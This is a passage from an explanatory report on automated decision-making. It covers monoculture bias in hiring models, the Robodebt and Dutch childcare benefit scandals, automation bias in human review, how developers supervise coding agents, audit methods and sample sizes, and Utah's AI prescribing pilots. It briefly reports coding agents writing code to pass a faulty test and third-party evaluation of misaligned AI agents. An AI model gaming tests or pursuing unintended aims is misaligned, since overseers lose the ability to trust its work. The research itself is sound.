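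In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) investigated the source of the agreement between models by testing ten of them before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Each model repeatedly chose between two candidates for a vacancy. The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. If the models' preferences were independent coin tosses, about 1 per cent of candidates would be excluded. The actual share was 5.6 per cent before post-training and 17.3 per cent after it.

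Most of the increase is probably innocent, because after post-training the models paid more attention to qualifications and so agreed more often on who was the better candidate. But that can't explain the difference by age. The same profiles appeared with different graduation dates, and the models excluded 20.1 per cent of the older candidates and 14.5 per cent of the younger ones. Human employers vary a good deal in how much they discriminate, so an older applicant may find the next firm fairer, but that is less likely if the next firm's model has the same bias.

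### Does a shared model leave more people without work?

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the danger. The calculation with ten screeners assumes that each employer hires everyone who passes, so more variety among screeners creates more jobs, but the number of jobs is roughly fixed. If three candidates compete for two jobs, one is left out whether or not the firms share a ranking, because after the first firm hires its favourite, the second chooses from the remaining two. If nothing is known about the rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left out in both cases. They add that a shared model could make discrimination easier to find, since every outcome can be traced to one ranking.

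They are right about the total, but it also matters who is left out. If the shared model wrongly ranks a good candidate last, she is last at every firm, and will be last again next year unless somebody changes the model. If firms use different models, the errors fall on different people at each firm, and she may be first somewhere else. Hedden and Raghavan, responding to a related argument, reply that firms do keep changing and testing their algorithms, which would give her another chance. They are more convinced by a different objection to a shared model, which is that several models together can draw on more information about the candidates than one.

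Kim and colleagues also simulated a market with a fixed number of jobs. When all firms used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. But the firms were less likely to hire the people whom human raters considered best. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when the firms' rankings were random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. This is good for people who have time for only a few applications, but it also means that someone whom the model has misjudged gains much less from applying to more firms after a rejection.

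## Why human review fails to stop wrong decisions

Organisations that use automated systems often promise that a person will check the results. A caseworker can read the whole file, phone the claimant and notice what the software missed, but whether they do depends on how the organisation has set up the job. In welfare scandals in Australia and the Netherlands, wrong outputs led to penalties. Australia had removed most human checking, while the Netherlands had kept it in a form that could achieve little.

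### Robodebt

The Australian government set up the Robodebt scheme to recover benefits it believed people should not have received. The scheme looked for debts going back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on a method called income averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator.

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and higher earnings reduce that fortnight's payment. Robodebt's software took a person's annual income from tax office figures, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

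Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, earning nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported zero, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. If the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned (invented rates, simpler than the real ones), the software calculates her entitlement as only A$100 a fortnight. It then issues her a debt of 13 × A$500, or A$6,500, although she owes nothing.

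Income averaging works for people whose pay never changes. Many people on benefits don't have such steady earnings, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose author wrote an expert report for the official inquiry. Students are particularly exposed because the academic and tax years don't coincide. Claimants could correct the average by supplying payslips, some of them years old, but if they didn't, the average stood.

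The Australian government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to official figures in the Senate committee report *Accountability and justice*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recounts that the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019 and reduced the existing ones to zero the following year.

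The Robodebt scheme produced wrong debts without a learned model. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of the automation as "a system of business rules", and an accountant could have found the flaw with basic arithmetic. The scheme was opaque because of the institution running it. Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaging alone, but the public didn't know about this advice. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers in 2017 that the scheme was demanding money people did not owe, but it continued for more than two years afterwards.

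It took a Royal Commission with a budget of about A$30 million to find out who had known what. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) then took evidence from more than 40 witnesses about the conduct of six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. Publishing the software's rules would have exposed the arithmetic, but not the legal advice or what managers did with the warnings.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes lawyer Raymond Sun's summary of the commission's message: "There should have been a human in the loop". A human reviewer would have helped if they had compared the woman's payslips with her fortnightly reports, which would have shown that there was no debt. An official who checked only whether the software had divided correctly by 26 would have approved the debt.

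### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays a benefit that covers much of what parents spend on childcare. It pays in advance, based on the parents' own estimates. From 2013 it scored applications with a risk model that learned from earlier cases, and officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), nobody told the officials why an application had scored highly, so they began each review knowing only that the score was high.

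The tax authority's model directly used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an input. The Dutch privacy regulator concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the authority €2.75 million the following year. Amsterdam later left nationality out of Smart Check, but still had to worry about proxies for it.

The recovery rules then turned small faults into very large debts. Suppose a year of nursery care costs €12,000, of which the state pays €10,000 and the parents owe €2,000, but the parents can document only €1,800 of their share. A proportionate rule might reclaim about €167 of the benefit, since the family has documented €11,800 of the €12,000. The tax authority often reclaimed the full €10,000, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law until October 2019. The authority also refused ordinary payment plans to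 parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. An official could therefore correctly find that €200 was undocumented and still start a process that ruined the family.

The official count of victims rose from about 26,000 in early 2021 to around 40,000 by 2025 as more parents came forward. A narrower count, of parents wrongly accused of fraud, is nearly 35,000. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in 2020, and the Dutch government resigned the following month.

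It is unclear how much of this harm the model caused. Investigators also targeted whole childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of every family that used them, which they could do without a score from the model. The strict repayment rules would have been cruel however the authority chose its cases. The model probably influenced who came under suspicion more than what happened to them afterwards, and its use of nationality mattered in that selection.

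### Why reviewers agree with the machine

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. It can make a reviewer follow a wrong recommendation or miss a problem the machine did not flag. Reviewers may defer to the machine out of laziness, but also because agreeing with a good system is usually sensible.

Suppose a system is wrong in 5 cases out of 100. A reviewer who always agrees with it makes 5 errors, while one who ignores it and is right 90 per cent of the time makes 10. Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than he introduces. If he overrules the system eight times and is right in four of them, there are still 5 errors, and he has spent a lot of time changing which people get the wrong decision. A useful reviewer needs some way to tell which cases to doubt, which is much harder than being generally careful.

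Lack of time makes human review less effective. An official with 200 flagged files and an eight-hour day has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each, perhaps enough to see that the flag is plausible but not to phone a nursery and check. Attention also drops when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures, similar to luggage X-rays, for a particular kind of object. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

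People who approve a software agent's actions probably stop checking carefully when almost every request is harmless. If an agent asks for permission 50 times a day and one request in 2,000 is dangerous, the user sees a dangerous one about every 40 working days, by which time clicking "approve" is a habit. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) calls this "approval fatigue". In Anthropic's internal use, confining its coding agent to a restricted area of the computer, where most actions can do little damage, cut the number of prompts by 84 per cent. Fewer prompts make users more likely to read each one, but don't guarantee it.

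Some reviewers have no evidence that could contradict the machine. The Dutch officials did not know the reasons for the score, and a caseworker who sees only the data the model used can at best repeat its reasoning. In studies of automation bias, researchers usually give people the contrary evidence and test whether they use it. In an office, someone has to look for that evidence, and a convincing score gives them less reason to do so.

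Reviewers may also be afraid to overrule the machine. An official who clears a flagged claim that later turns out to be fraudulent has left a record of ignoring a warning. If she follows the flag and penalises an honest claimant, she can cite the score in her defence, and the mistake may never come to light. There is less evidence for this fear than for automation bias, since people don't readily admit to it, but the incentives favour agreeing with the machine.

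### What experiments have found

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations, with recommendations from what appeared to be an AI system. The researchers controlled the recommendations and made some favour one race. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they worked alone or with unbiased recommendations, but when the recommendations favoured one race, people favoured it too in up to 90 per cent of cases. The recommendations sometimes influenced even people who considered them poor or unimportant.

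The candidates they compared were equally qualified, so following the system did not mean choosing someone visibly worse. This makes the experiment a demanding test in one respect, because the résumés gave people little reason to disagree with the system. It is also realistic, since an employer who has several good applicants and wants a quick decision is in much the same position. The bias then gets past the human reviewer without anyone making an obvious mistake.

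Even doctors trained to evaluate AI answers critically can reason less well when the AI is wrong. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its answers (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. Half received sound advice throughout, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9 per cent among doctors who received only sound advice and 73.3 per cent among those who received some wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

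If the loss all came from the three cases with errors, as seems likely, the doctors' scores on those cases fell by more than 20 points. The trial was small and used written cases, and a doctor with a real patient could ask more questions or order a test. But the doctors had relevant expertise, recent training and the evidence in front of them, which is more than many benefits officials have.

Human review can also work, as it did in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff there use a risk score, calculated from administrative records, to help decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff, who did not know about the fault, were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score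 was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

Another study of the same hotline, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), compared four years of decisions with what the algorithm alone would have decided. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward was 9 per cent with the workers' decisions, and would have been 20 per cent with the algorithm alone. This shows that staff were not just approving scores, though a smaller gap does not prove that more of the decisions were right.

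Differences in information probably explain the contrast. The hotline workers had spoken to the person making the report and knew what had allegedly happened to the child, while the score came from government records. A high score for a family with a long history of contact with welfare services could look wrong beside a trivial complaint. Wilson's volunteers had no comparable information. The doctors still performed worse despite having it, so contrary evidence is not enough to stop people from following a machine's wrong advice when that advice is fluent and comes with plausible reasons.

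### How developers supervise agents

Software developers ought to be good at supervising agents, because they can read the code, stop the program and throw away its work without asking anyone. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents.

Much of the supervision happens before the agent starts. Developers give it standing instructions, list actions it may not take, agree on a plan with it and split large jobs into pieces small enough to check. They rarely watch it work. Most never looked at its reasoning as it ran, and those who did mostly skimmed. One developer found that correcting an agent midway didn't help when it went off course, and preferred to start again with a new prompt.

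Most of the discussion concerned review after the agent had finished. Several developers found agents' code harder to understand because they hadn't written it themselves, and there was a great deal of it. Asking for a correction often meant reviewing everything again, since the agent might have changed something else. One developer still insisted, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Others used four shortcuts:

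- They judged the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries or lists of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Each shortcut saves time and usually gives the right answer, but fails when review matters most. For example, tests are little help against agents like those in Vaid's experiments, which wrote code to satisfy a faulty test. The fourth shortcut is automation bias, as when a developer using an unfamiliar code library said, "I usually will have to trust the model."

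One participant put the same question to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. This is probably better than asking one agent twice, but models from different companies share many errors, so the second agent may make the same mistake as the first.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can fully inspect everything an agent does. That is fair to the developers, who have deadlines, but with these shortcuts, "a developer reviewed the code" can describe anything from reading each line to glancing at a test result. The interviews aren't enough to establish how common each practice is. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. Agents have also taken on much longer jobs since the interviews, which took place in July and August 2025. Longer jobs leave more to review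 and give developers more reason to skim.

One developer also keeps a list of things the agent may never delete. If the software enforces the list, this protection, unlike review, doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

### Who gets the blame

When review fails, the reviewer is often the easiest person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) compares this with the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" protects the system instead, because responsibility falls on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over what the system did.

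Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because the structure of the system produces it. In aviation, for example, under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it hands control to the pilot with the specified amount of time to react. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft, and the crew did not recover from a stall at high altitude. Because the autopilot had done what its certification required, only the pilots could be counted as having failed.

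On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber's software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

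Later events supported part of Elish's prediction. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the safety driver, the only person convicted, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But she also had more direct control over the car than anyone else at the time of the crash. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that she had been looking at her phone and that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause. It thought an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash.

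Elish's own phrase, "limited control", therefore fits this case better than the popular version of the theory, in which blame falls on the person with the least control. The NTSB also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its safety drivers and doing too little about complacency. Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one, then relied on that person to stay alert for hours in a car that mostly drove itself, a task that decades of research had shown people do badly. The driver was at fault, but Uber had designed a job in which somebody was likely to make the same mistake.

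Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians entered commands quickly, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. An operator is more likely to become a crumple zone in the first days after a dramatic accident, before anyone has examined the software. If a Waymo car had hit a child on East Oltorf Street, the remote worker who answered "No" would have been an obvious person to blame.

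There is not enough public information to tell whether automation bias contributed to the deaths of about 120 children in a strike on a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That rate doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing this target, because many people may have worked in parallel. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). These accounts could both be true, since software can process an outdated record as designed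 and a hurried reviewer can then accept it. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.

### When review works

The cases and experiments suggest that, for review to be useful, reviewers need the authority to overrule the system without damaging their careers. Allegheny's staff could overrule it with a supervisor's approval, while Colleen Taylor could warn her managers but not stop the debts. Reviewers also need enough time to investigate the cases they doubt, so giving them fewer cases may help more than telling them to be careful.

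The third condition is that reviewers have evidence the system did not use, such as a payslip or a conversation with the claimant. It also helps if reviewers record their own view before they see the score. This takes longer, but it keeps the score from influencing which facts they notice.

Finally, reviewers need feedback on their errors, or they can't learn when to doubt the system. Airports insert fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tell screeners afterwards whether they missed one. A welfare office could add 100 files with known false flags to the normal queue. If staff overturned only 30 of those flags, managers would know that human review was missing most false flags.

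In November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model that helps select Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age. The department said that staff will make all the decisions. A spokesperson gave a similar assurance in an earlier Big Issue report, saying that a member of staff would always make the final decision on fraud or error.

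The assurance that staff make the final decision covers what happens after a claim has been selected, but selection can itself do harm. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that until 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions routinely suspended claims flagged by an earlier model while officials investigated, so payments stopped before staff made the final decision.

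A review can be a burden even if payments continue. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose claim the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) repeatedly reviewed from August 2024, although it knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. The DWP is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews but twice started a new one sooner. The first review found that she had to repay nearly £2,000. The article doesn't say that AI selected her. Human staff could have stopped the reviews at any point but did so only in November 2026, after she had complained several times and her doctor had warned the department about the risk to her.

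*Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) predicts that millions of claimants will go through such reviews in the coming years. In 2024–25, about 20 per cent of the reviewed claims were incorrect, so around four in five people were reviewed although their claims were correct.

The department's record on the four conditions is mixed. Its staff have some authority to disagree with software. GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions* reports that staff had to correct 65 per cent of the results from a text-matching tool used between 2020 and 2024. This is encouraging, but people stay alert when a tool is wrong that often, and a bad match between two phrases is easy to spot. Staff would find it much harder to catch errors in a risk score that is usually right and gives no reason.

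The department's other long-running model is closer to the new one. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a classifier that assesses the risk of requests for an advance on a first payment. DWP told a committee of MPs that over three years, staff had reviewed and rejected around 7,000 requests the model had flagged as high risk. We can't tell how often staff disagree with the model without also knowing how many high-risk requests they approved. If they reviewed 7,100 requests, they agreed with it almost every time, but if they reviewed 20,000, they overruled it in most cases.

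Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that comparison with human review showed the advances model was referring too many claimants aged 35 and over. The department could find this because people had checked the referrals, which is a good argument for using human review as a source of evidence about the model. But the department had little data on other protected groups.

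In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of these were upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. The department replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. This reply is compatible with the November trial, because a review is not formally a fraud investigation, but it does not answer the MP's question about unequal treatment.

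The department could test its assurance fairly cheaply. It could mix a random sample of claims with those the model selected, without telling staff which were which. It could give staff a second random sample and tell them that the model had flagged every claim in it. If staff found fault noticeably more often in the second random sample than in the first, being told of a flag would be influencing their decisions, even though a person had made each one.

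## How audits are done and what they miss

An audit is a systematic test of a system's behaviour against a stated standard. What auditors find depends largely on how much access the system's owner gives them:

| Kind of audit | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Two versions of a case that differ in one attribute | Any difference in the system's answers | Unfairness that works through other inputs |
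| Simulated accounts | Invented users with different profiles and habits | What the system shows or offers each of them | How it treats real people with long histories |
| User reports | Complaints and posts from the public | Kinds of harm, sometimes early | How common a harm is, or harm nobody noticed |
| Analysis run by the owner | The auditor's instructions and the owner's records | Totals for each group | False records, or patterns the auditor did not ask about |
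| Full access | Model, data, documents and answers from staff | Causes as well as results | What customers later do with the system |

### Testing from outside

The hiring experiments that changed the name on an application were paired tests. Cha notes that auditors also vary dialect. If the two versions differ in only one attribute and the answers differ consistently, that attribute must be the cause. But a test that changes only one attribute can miss bias. Smart Check's model flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often, yet a paired test that changed only nationality would have found no bias, because nationality was not one of the model's inputs.

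Auditors can use simulated accounts to test systems that adapt to their users. They might create 50 accounts that browse like students and 50 that browse like pensioners, then compare the prices each group is offered. In *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017) instead built Robin, a browser plug-in that monitored what consenting users saw on an approved list of websites. Robin captures real histories, but only those of people willing to share them.

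Auditors can also start from people's own reports of harm. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts and collected 575,000 about harm from AI. Some concerned problems an expert might not have thought to test for, such as grief after a company discontinued an AI companion.

The filter's reported accuracy shows how easily auditors can overestimate their coverage. Rowe and colleagues checked 50 posts the filter had kept and 50 it had discarded. Their figures imply that it was right about 35 of the kept posts and 49 of the discarded ones, so it found 35 of the 36 relevant posts in the sample, or 97 per cent. However, the filter discarded about nine posts for every one it kept. If one in 50 of the roughly five million discarded posts was relevant, it missed about 100,000 relevant posts and found around 80 per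 cent of the total. That estimate rests on a single misjudged post, so the true percentage could be much higher or lower.

Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. A larger problem is that people can only report what they notice. The Anthropic employees whose agents got worse prices would not have known to post about it. Cha adds that asking people to explain how a system harms them makes them give up time and privacy, and that this burden falls most heavily on minorities.

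*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites a combined analysis of 151 independent audits, which found that about 8 to 10 per cent of algorithmic recommendations were potentially harmful. This figure is not a reliable estimate for AI systems in general, because auditors presumably choose systems and topics where they expect trouble, much as Amsterdam's investigators mostly saw applications that somebody already suspected.

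### When the owner runs the tests

Amsterdam could not legally give Lighthouse Reports the records of individual welfare applicants. The reporters had the model's code and documentation, so they designed tests for the city to run on the real data. The city ran them on three datasets, with the model before and after reweighting, and sent back totals. It counted correct and incorrect flags and clearances by gender, three age limits, two definitions of nationality, and full-time and part-time parenthood.

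These totals made the earlier comparisons of Smart Check's error rates possible. But the city counted women separately from non-Dutch applicants, so the totals cannot show how the model treated non-Dutch women, the kind of gap that Hans de Zwart had warned about. An auditor with the individual records could have checked this in minutes, while one with only the totals has to think of the question in advance and ask the owner to run another test.

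The arrangement also required trusting the city. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have sent wrong or invented numbers, though it saw no sign of this and the results largely matched unpublished internal reports. Some checks don't depend on that trust. For example, if the records are complete, the number of wrong flags for men and women combined must equal the number for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants combined. Comparing these totals would catch a careless mistake, but not records that the system's owner altered before counting.

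Lighthouse Reports was more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own results. Developers normally train a model on some past cases and test it on the rest, but Amsterdam could not recreate this split. If training cases end up in the test set, a model can look more accurate than it is. The new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they supported the same conclusions.

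This doesn't necessarily mean anyone was dishonest, because a random split is hard to repeat unless someone saved the list of cases or the settings that produced it. Amsterdam had at least looked for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

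Lighthouse Reports thinks this kind of remote access could become a template for auditing public systems without exposing personal data. That seems right, provided the owner is required to keep an exact copy of the data, the split between training and test data, and the code for every version it uses. Otherwise the auditor may be testing a slightly different system from the one that made the decisions.

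### What full access adds

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had some of the deepest access to AI companies' models so far. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from misaligned AI agents, meaning agents that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

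Documents and staff can be as useful to auditors as the model itself. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of an Anthropic risk report. METR's reviewers read a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that the public cannot see, and they received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews, with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers can see how the reviewers' opinion changed, but not all of the evidence behind it.

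*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the general case for this kind of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access can also inspect the model's weights and internal calculations, and retrain it. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents, data and internal test results related to the model.

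Their main reason is that some failures occur only with unusual inputs, which a black-box tester has to find by guesswork. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer. Briefly retraining the model can show whether a dangerous ability is gone or only hidden. Auditors can also use documents to decide what to test. In September 2025, an auditor who had read that Waymo's August release changed the prediction method could have gone straight to testing the features that depend on it. Without that information, a tester outside the company would have had to encounter a school bus in a situation that triggered the failure.

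Companies have reasonable objections to giving auditors access. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the product, and its training methods are trade secrets. Logs contain customers' private conversations, and a detailed account of a dangerous ability might help someone use it. Casper and colleagues reply that companies can give access without handing over a copy. They can run the auditor's analyses through a controlled interface, let auditors work in a secure room on company premises, and bind them by contract. These measures reduce the risk considerably, but each additional person with access still adds a little.

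When Casper and colleagues were writing, outside testing mostly meant trying out a model before release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. The company reported in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, that outside testers of its o3 model received both early versions and the final release candidates. But according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had less time with o3 than with an earlier model. METR thought more effort would have produced higher scores, and it did not regard testing before release as sufficient on its own.

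In late 2026 two companies went further. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

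Even a narrow right to redact can let a company withhold important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimated how much faster the company's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgment, much as Lighthouse Reports had to rely on Amsterdam's.

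A developer's own auditors also cannot see every use of the model. Karvonen and Marks found bias in hiring after they added a company's careers page and a strict quota to the prompt. An employer would add those details long after the audit ended.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose an auditor checks n independent cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 cases without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

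Driverless cars need far more testing, because fatal crashes are so rare. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. At two million miles a week, roughly what Waymo's cars were driving in autumn 2025, that would take more than two and a half years, and the software would change many times before the test was over.

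Comparing two groups also takes more cases than people tend to expect. Auditors usually want 80 per cent power, meaning that they would detect a real gap of a given size four times out of five. With the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' flag rates. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample:

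| Flag rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |
| 10% and 11% | about 14,700 |

Amsterdam's pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. An audit of that size would probably miss a difference between rates of 10 and 12 per cent. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore not very informative unless the report also gives the smallest difference the auditor could have detected.

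### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors must independently approve every prescription before it is issued. The AI then prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly, until the pilot reaches 500 patients. After that, doctors review a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has referred to a doctor.

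Suppose the AI makes a particular error once in 1,000 prescriptions, and each patient gets one prescription. The chance that the error does not occur in the first 100 is 90 per cent. The chance that all 500 checks miss it is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. This assumes that the doctors spot every error in the prescriptions they check. If they missed 30 per cent, as the volunteers searching pictures for very rare objects did, the chance would rise to about 70 per cent.

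In the third stage, the monthly sample would include only one in ten of these errors. On average, 10,000 prescriptions would go out, ten of them with the error, before the sample included an error. A patient's bad reaction would probably reveal the error sooner, but a patient whose cream didn't work might just stop using it.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The agreement target is weaker than it sounds. A system with a long-run agreement rate of 93 per cent would still have about a 29 per cent chance of agreeing with doctors in at least 95 of 100 cases. And if doctors would refuse treatment to only four patients in 100, an AI that prescribed to everyone would agree with them 96 per cent of the time.

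Utah guards against that last problem in a separate pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports that give the rate of agreement separately for renewals the AI accepted and those it denied, so an AI that never refused anyone would be easy to spot.

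Agreement between an AI and a doctor doesn't prove that the AI is right, either. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which its AI and the human clinician gave the same top diagnosis 81 per cent of the time. Where the diagnoses differed, experts judged the AI's performance better in 36 per cent of cases. A disagreement is still a useful sign that somebody should review the case, even if the doctor turns out to be wrong.

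Utah's prescription renewal pilot covers 192 drugs and has more checks. Doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. An error that affects one in 1,000 patients would have about a 29 per cent chance of not occurring among those 1,250.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the renewal pilot immediately. The state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). This was a good answer about the patients then in the pilot, but a less convincing one about the final phase, when doctors will see only a random sample of renewals, although the state must be satisfied with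 the first two phases before the final one can begin.

Five hundred checks may well be enough for acne, where most mistakes do little damage and a doctor can correct them, but would be far too few for a drug where one error in 1,000 could kill. The number of checks should therefore depend on the worst plausible error as well as on how often the AI and the doctors usually agree.

### Why a good result may not hold

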